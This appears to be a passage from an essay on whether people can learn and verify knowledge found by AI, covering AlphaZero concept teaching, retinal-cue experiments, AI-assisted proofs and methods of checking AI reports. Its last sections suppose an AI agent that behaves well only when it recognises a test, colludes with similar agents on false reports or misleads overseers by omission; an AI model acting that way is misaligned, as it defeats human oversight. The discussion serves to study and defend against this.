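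Sotala explains that Bostrom's examples of differences in quality include animals that can't match human abilities even after intensive training by people. A chimpanzee would probably not learn algebra even if it had another thousand years. Bostrom can apply this comparison to machines only if there is at least one more step above us like the one from animals to people. Deutsch denies that there is, because he thinks the earlier step brought universality, after which only speed and memory can improve.

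Bostrom also distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can bring about by building other minds. If people can build a quality superintelligence, whatever it achieves is within our indirect reach. But we might not understand what it achieves, just as someone who builds a machine that proves a theorem may be unable to follow the proof.

The philosopher Colin McGinn set out the best-known version of the idea of a permanent limit in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is "cognitively closed" to something if it can never form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys, for instance, can't form the concept of an electron. McGinn thought that people are closed to whatever explains how the brain produces consciousness. We observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he thought that no concept we could build from either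 would connect them.

McGinn's argument depends on the premise that our ways of forming concepts are fixed and stay close to what we can perceive. Physics seems to be a counterexample, since nobody perceives curved spacetime. He replied that physicists reach such ideas by extending what they observe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys can't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness.

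McGinn's limit depends on the kind of mind, so a machine with different ways of forming concepts might not share it. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm this, because people would need to recognise an answer they couldn't grasp. The lack of agreed examples is therefore weak evidence that no such limits exist. Experiments can settle the narrower question of whether people can learn particular things that machines have already found.

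### Teaching grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess ideas from AlphaZero to some of the world's best players. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves.

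The researchers looked for directions in the network's activity that distinguish a good plan from a worse one. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations after t moves of AlphaZero's preferred plan, and zₜ⁻ the activations at the same point in an inferior one. They looked for a list of weights v for which

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻

at every step, and favoured lists in which most weights were zero. Each v represents a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's plan increases more than the alternative does. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

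Most candidates were familiar or useless, so the researchers filtered them and kept fewer than 2%. They used examples of each concept to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it, then checked whether that version improved on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games didn't represent them consistently better than activations from human games.

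Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in three stages:

1. They solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles for each concept.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

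| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would advance a pawn to chase it away, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

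The gains are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. With only four players, differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could have strongly affected the results. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, rather than learning the particular concepts. A second group that studied other surprising AlphaZero moves would have helped distinguish these explanations. Because the researchers chose concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn, the results also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

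The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts from examples, and even the researchers found these concepts hard to put into words. People can therefore acquire some of a machine's skill without a verbal explanation. But they still can't search as many positions as AlphaZero does, so learning its concepts removes only part of its advantage.

### Learning to read a retina

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes another experiment, which gave people explicit cues. The researchers trained a network to tell men's retinas from women's, then tried to find out which features it used. Heat maps highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc. The researchers also altered photographs to make the network classify them more strongly as male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper disc.

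The researchers used these pictures to suggest 14 specific differences that might exist between men's and women's eyes. Nine showed up in measurements of 100 new photographs. The researchers tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five appeared again. On average, men's retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches and junctions, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter, and a darker area around the optic disc.

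These differences are small. Men's retinas averaged 351 vessel branches and women's 335, but the numbers varied so much within each sex that a randomly chosen man would have more branches than a randomly chosen woman only about 58% of the time.

The researchers taught the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Training took about 15 minutes, including 50 practice questions with feedback. Before and after training, participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and chose the man's. The share of pairs they got right is equivalent to a network's AUC, so we can compare people and networks directly, though they judged different photographs.

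| Who or what judged the pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, before training | 51.6% |
| Ophthalmologists, after training | 65.9% |
| Non-experts, before training | 52.0% |
| Non-experts, after training | 66.2% |
| The network that suggested the cues | 73% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 97% |

Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the researchers had found out from their network. That seems possible but hard to establish, since the network scored only 66% on a second collection of photographs. The study also had no group that practised with feedback but was never told about the cues, so some of the gain could have come from practice alone.

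Years of clinical experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. The researchers compare this with an older study of how people tell the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that usually takes long experience to learn. Beginners in that study did about as well as professionals once someone explained a simple visual cue to them. In both cases, finding the cue seems to have been harder than learning to use it.

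People still can't come close to the 97% that Poplin and colleagues' network achieved with about 1.8 million training photographs. Researchers may not have found the remaining cues yet. Or the network may combine hundreds of faint cues that a person could measure one by one but not judge at a glance. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues have since begun using similar methods to study a more medically useful question, whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women, in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025).

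### Proofs that nobody fully understands

In mathematics, people can be sure that a result is true without understanding it well. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, a computer checked more than a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody holds all the cases in mind.

AI has made this situation more common. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture concerns transformations made from polynomials, such as

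(x, y) → (x + y², y).

Another polynomial transformation, which subtracts y², reverses this one. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a transformation stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial transformation reverses the original.

A counterexample can be easy to check. Given a transformation with a constant determinant that sends two different points to the same place, a computer can quickly confirm both properties. It may be much harder to understand why such a transformation exists or how anyone could have found it. According to Noahpinion, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, used AI to help him understand the solution.

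Tao's case supports both sides a little. Even an exceptional expert wanted help understanding a machine's result, but a machine could provide some of that help. The anecdote doesn't show how much Tao came to understand, or how much he could have worked out alone with more time.

### Judging reports that you can't verify directly

A proof checker can confirm a theorem even if no one understands the proof. No such checker exists for a claim that a patient will develop dementia, or that a radio reflection comes from a person behind a wall, so people who rely on these claims have to check them another way.

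The most direct method is to compare a system's predictions with what happens. Suppose a system is right in all of n independent tests. We can be 95% confident that its error rate is below the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which is approximately 3/n. After 300 tests without an error, we could be fairly confident that the system is wrong less than 1% of the time. To show that it is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, we would need about 30,000 tests.

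This works only if future cases resemble the tests. The retinal network built by Korot and colleagues, for instance, did worse on photographs from a different source. More generally, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes in the same field. A person who can solve hard problems can usually solve easier ones of the same kind, but we can't assume this about a machine.

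Testing also requires outcomes that arrive soon enough and often enough. Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's comparison of professions. Weather forecasters develop expertise because they make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Court judges and stockbrokers were among the groups with poor judgement. In fields like these, where feedback is poor, people would also struggle to tell whether a machine was any better.

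If it takes a long time to learn the outcome, people can compare independent instruments. A radar satellite and an optical satellite respond to different properties of the ground, so if both indicate a flood, there probably is one. Suppose each instrument gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm only 1% of the time. But if a common fault causes both to give a false alarm in 5% of cases, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a flood.

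AI systems often share faults because developers train them on similar data. Two networks could agree about a set of X-rays because both have learned the same shortcut. Sensors that measure different things protect better against shared faults, as long as the same model doesn't interpret them all. Some channels, such as the activity inside a network, may have no independent second instrument.

People can also ask for a translation, which works best when the machine uses concepts they already have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that such concepts were harder to read in the deeper layers of another strong chess network. The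 accuracy of these readings reached 85% in the early layers but was only 50–65% in the deeper ones, which contribute more to the network's strong play. A translation into human concepts could therefore miss much of what makes the network play well.

Translations can also be wrong, as with the descriptions of a language model's activity that contain false details. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* connects the AlphaZero work to eliciting latent knowledge, the broader AI safety problem of how to extract a model's knowledge when people can't check its answers. It cites the researcher Collin Burns, who argues that similar methods could work on superhuman systems in the average case. Success in the average case would be useful, but it wouldn't guarantee success in the cases people worry about most.

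The retinal experiment is a good example of combining translation with testing. From pictures of what the network had learned, the researchers proposed 14 plausible differences, but only five were confirmed in both rounds of measurement. If they had trusted their first interpretation, most of what they taught the doctors would have been unsupported.

### Systems with goals of their own

These methods are mainly designed to catch mistakes. When Sotala surveyed the advantages digital minds could have, he thought the crucial risk was that people might create minds whose goals differ greatly from humanity's and which are better than humanity at achieving their goals. He considered this worse than mistakes, because he expected that only a narrow range of goals would lead to results people would welcome.

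A sense that people lack could add to this risk by helping such a mind to act effectively, for example by finding weaknesses in software that no human programmer would notice. It could also make the mind harder to supervise, because people would depend on it to tell them what it had detected, and it could mislead them simply by leaving something out. A predictor that only estimates the chance of heart disease poses much less of this risk than an agent that can choose what to investigate and report.

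An agent with different goals could also undermine each method of checking. It might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Two agents with similar goals might support each other's false reports, and a translator built from the same model might leave out whatever the original hides. People can get around some of these problems by using sensors that the agent doesn't control, and by choosing at random which reports to check so that the agent can't predict them.

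All of this could happen even if people could eventually understand the agent's abilities. If an expert needs a day to verify a report and an agent produces a thousand a day, people can check only a small sample. Suppose one report in a hundred is false. A random sample of 300 would include at least one false report about 95% of the time, but a sample of 50 only about 39% of the time. Random checks can therefore reveal an agent that often misleads people, but would probably miss one that misleads them only once, when it matters most.
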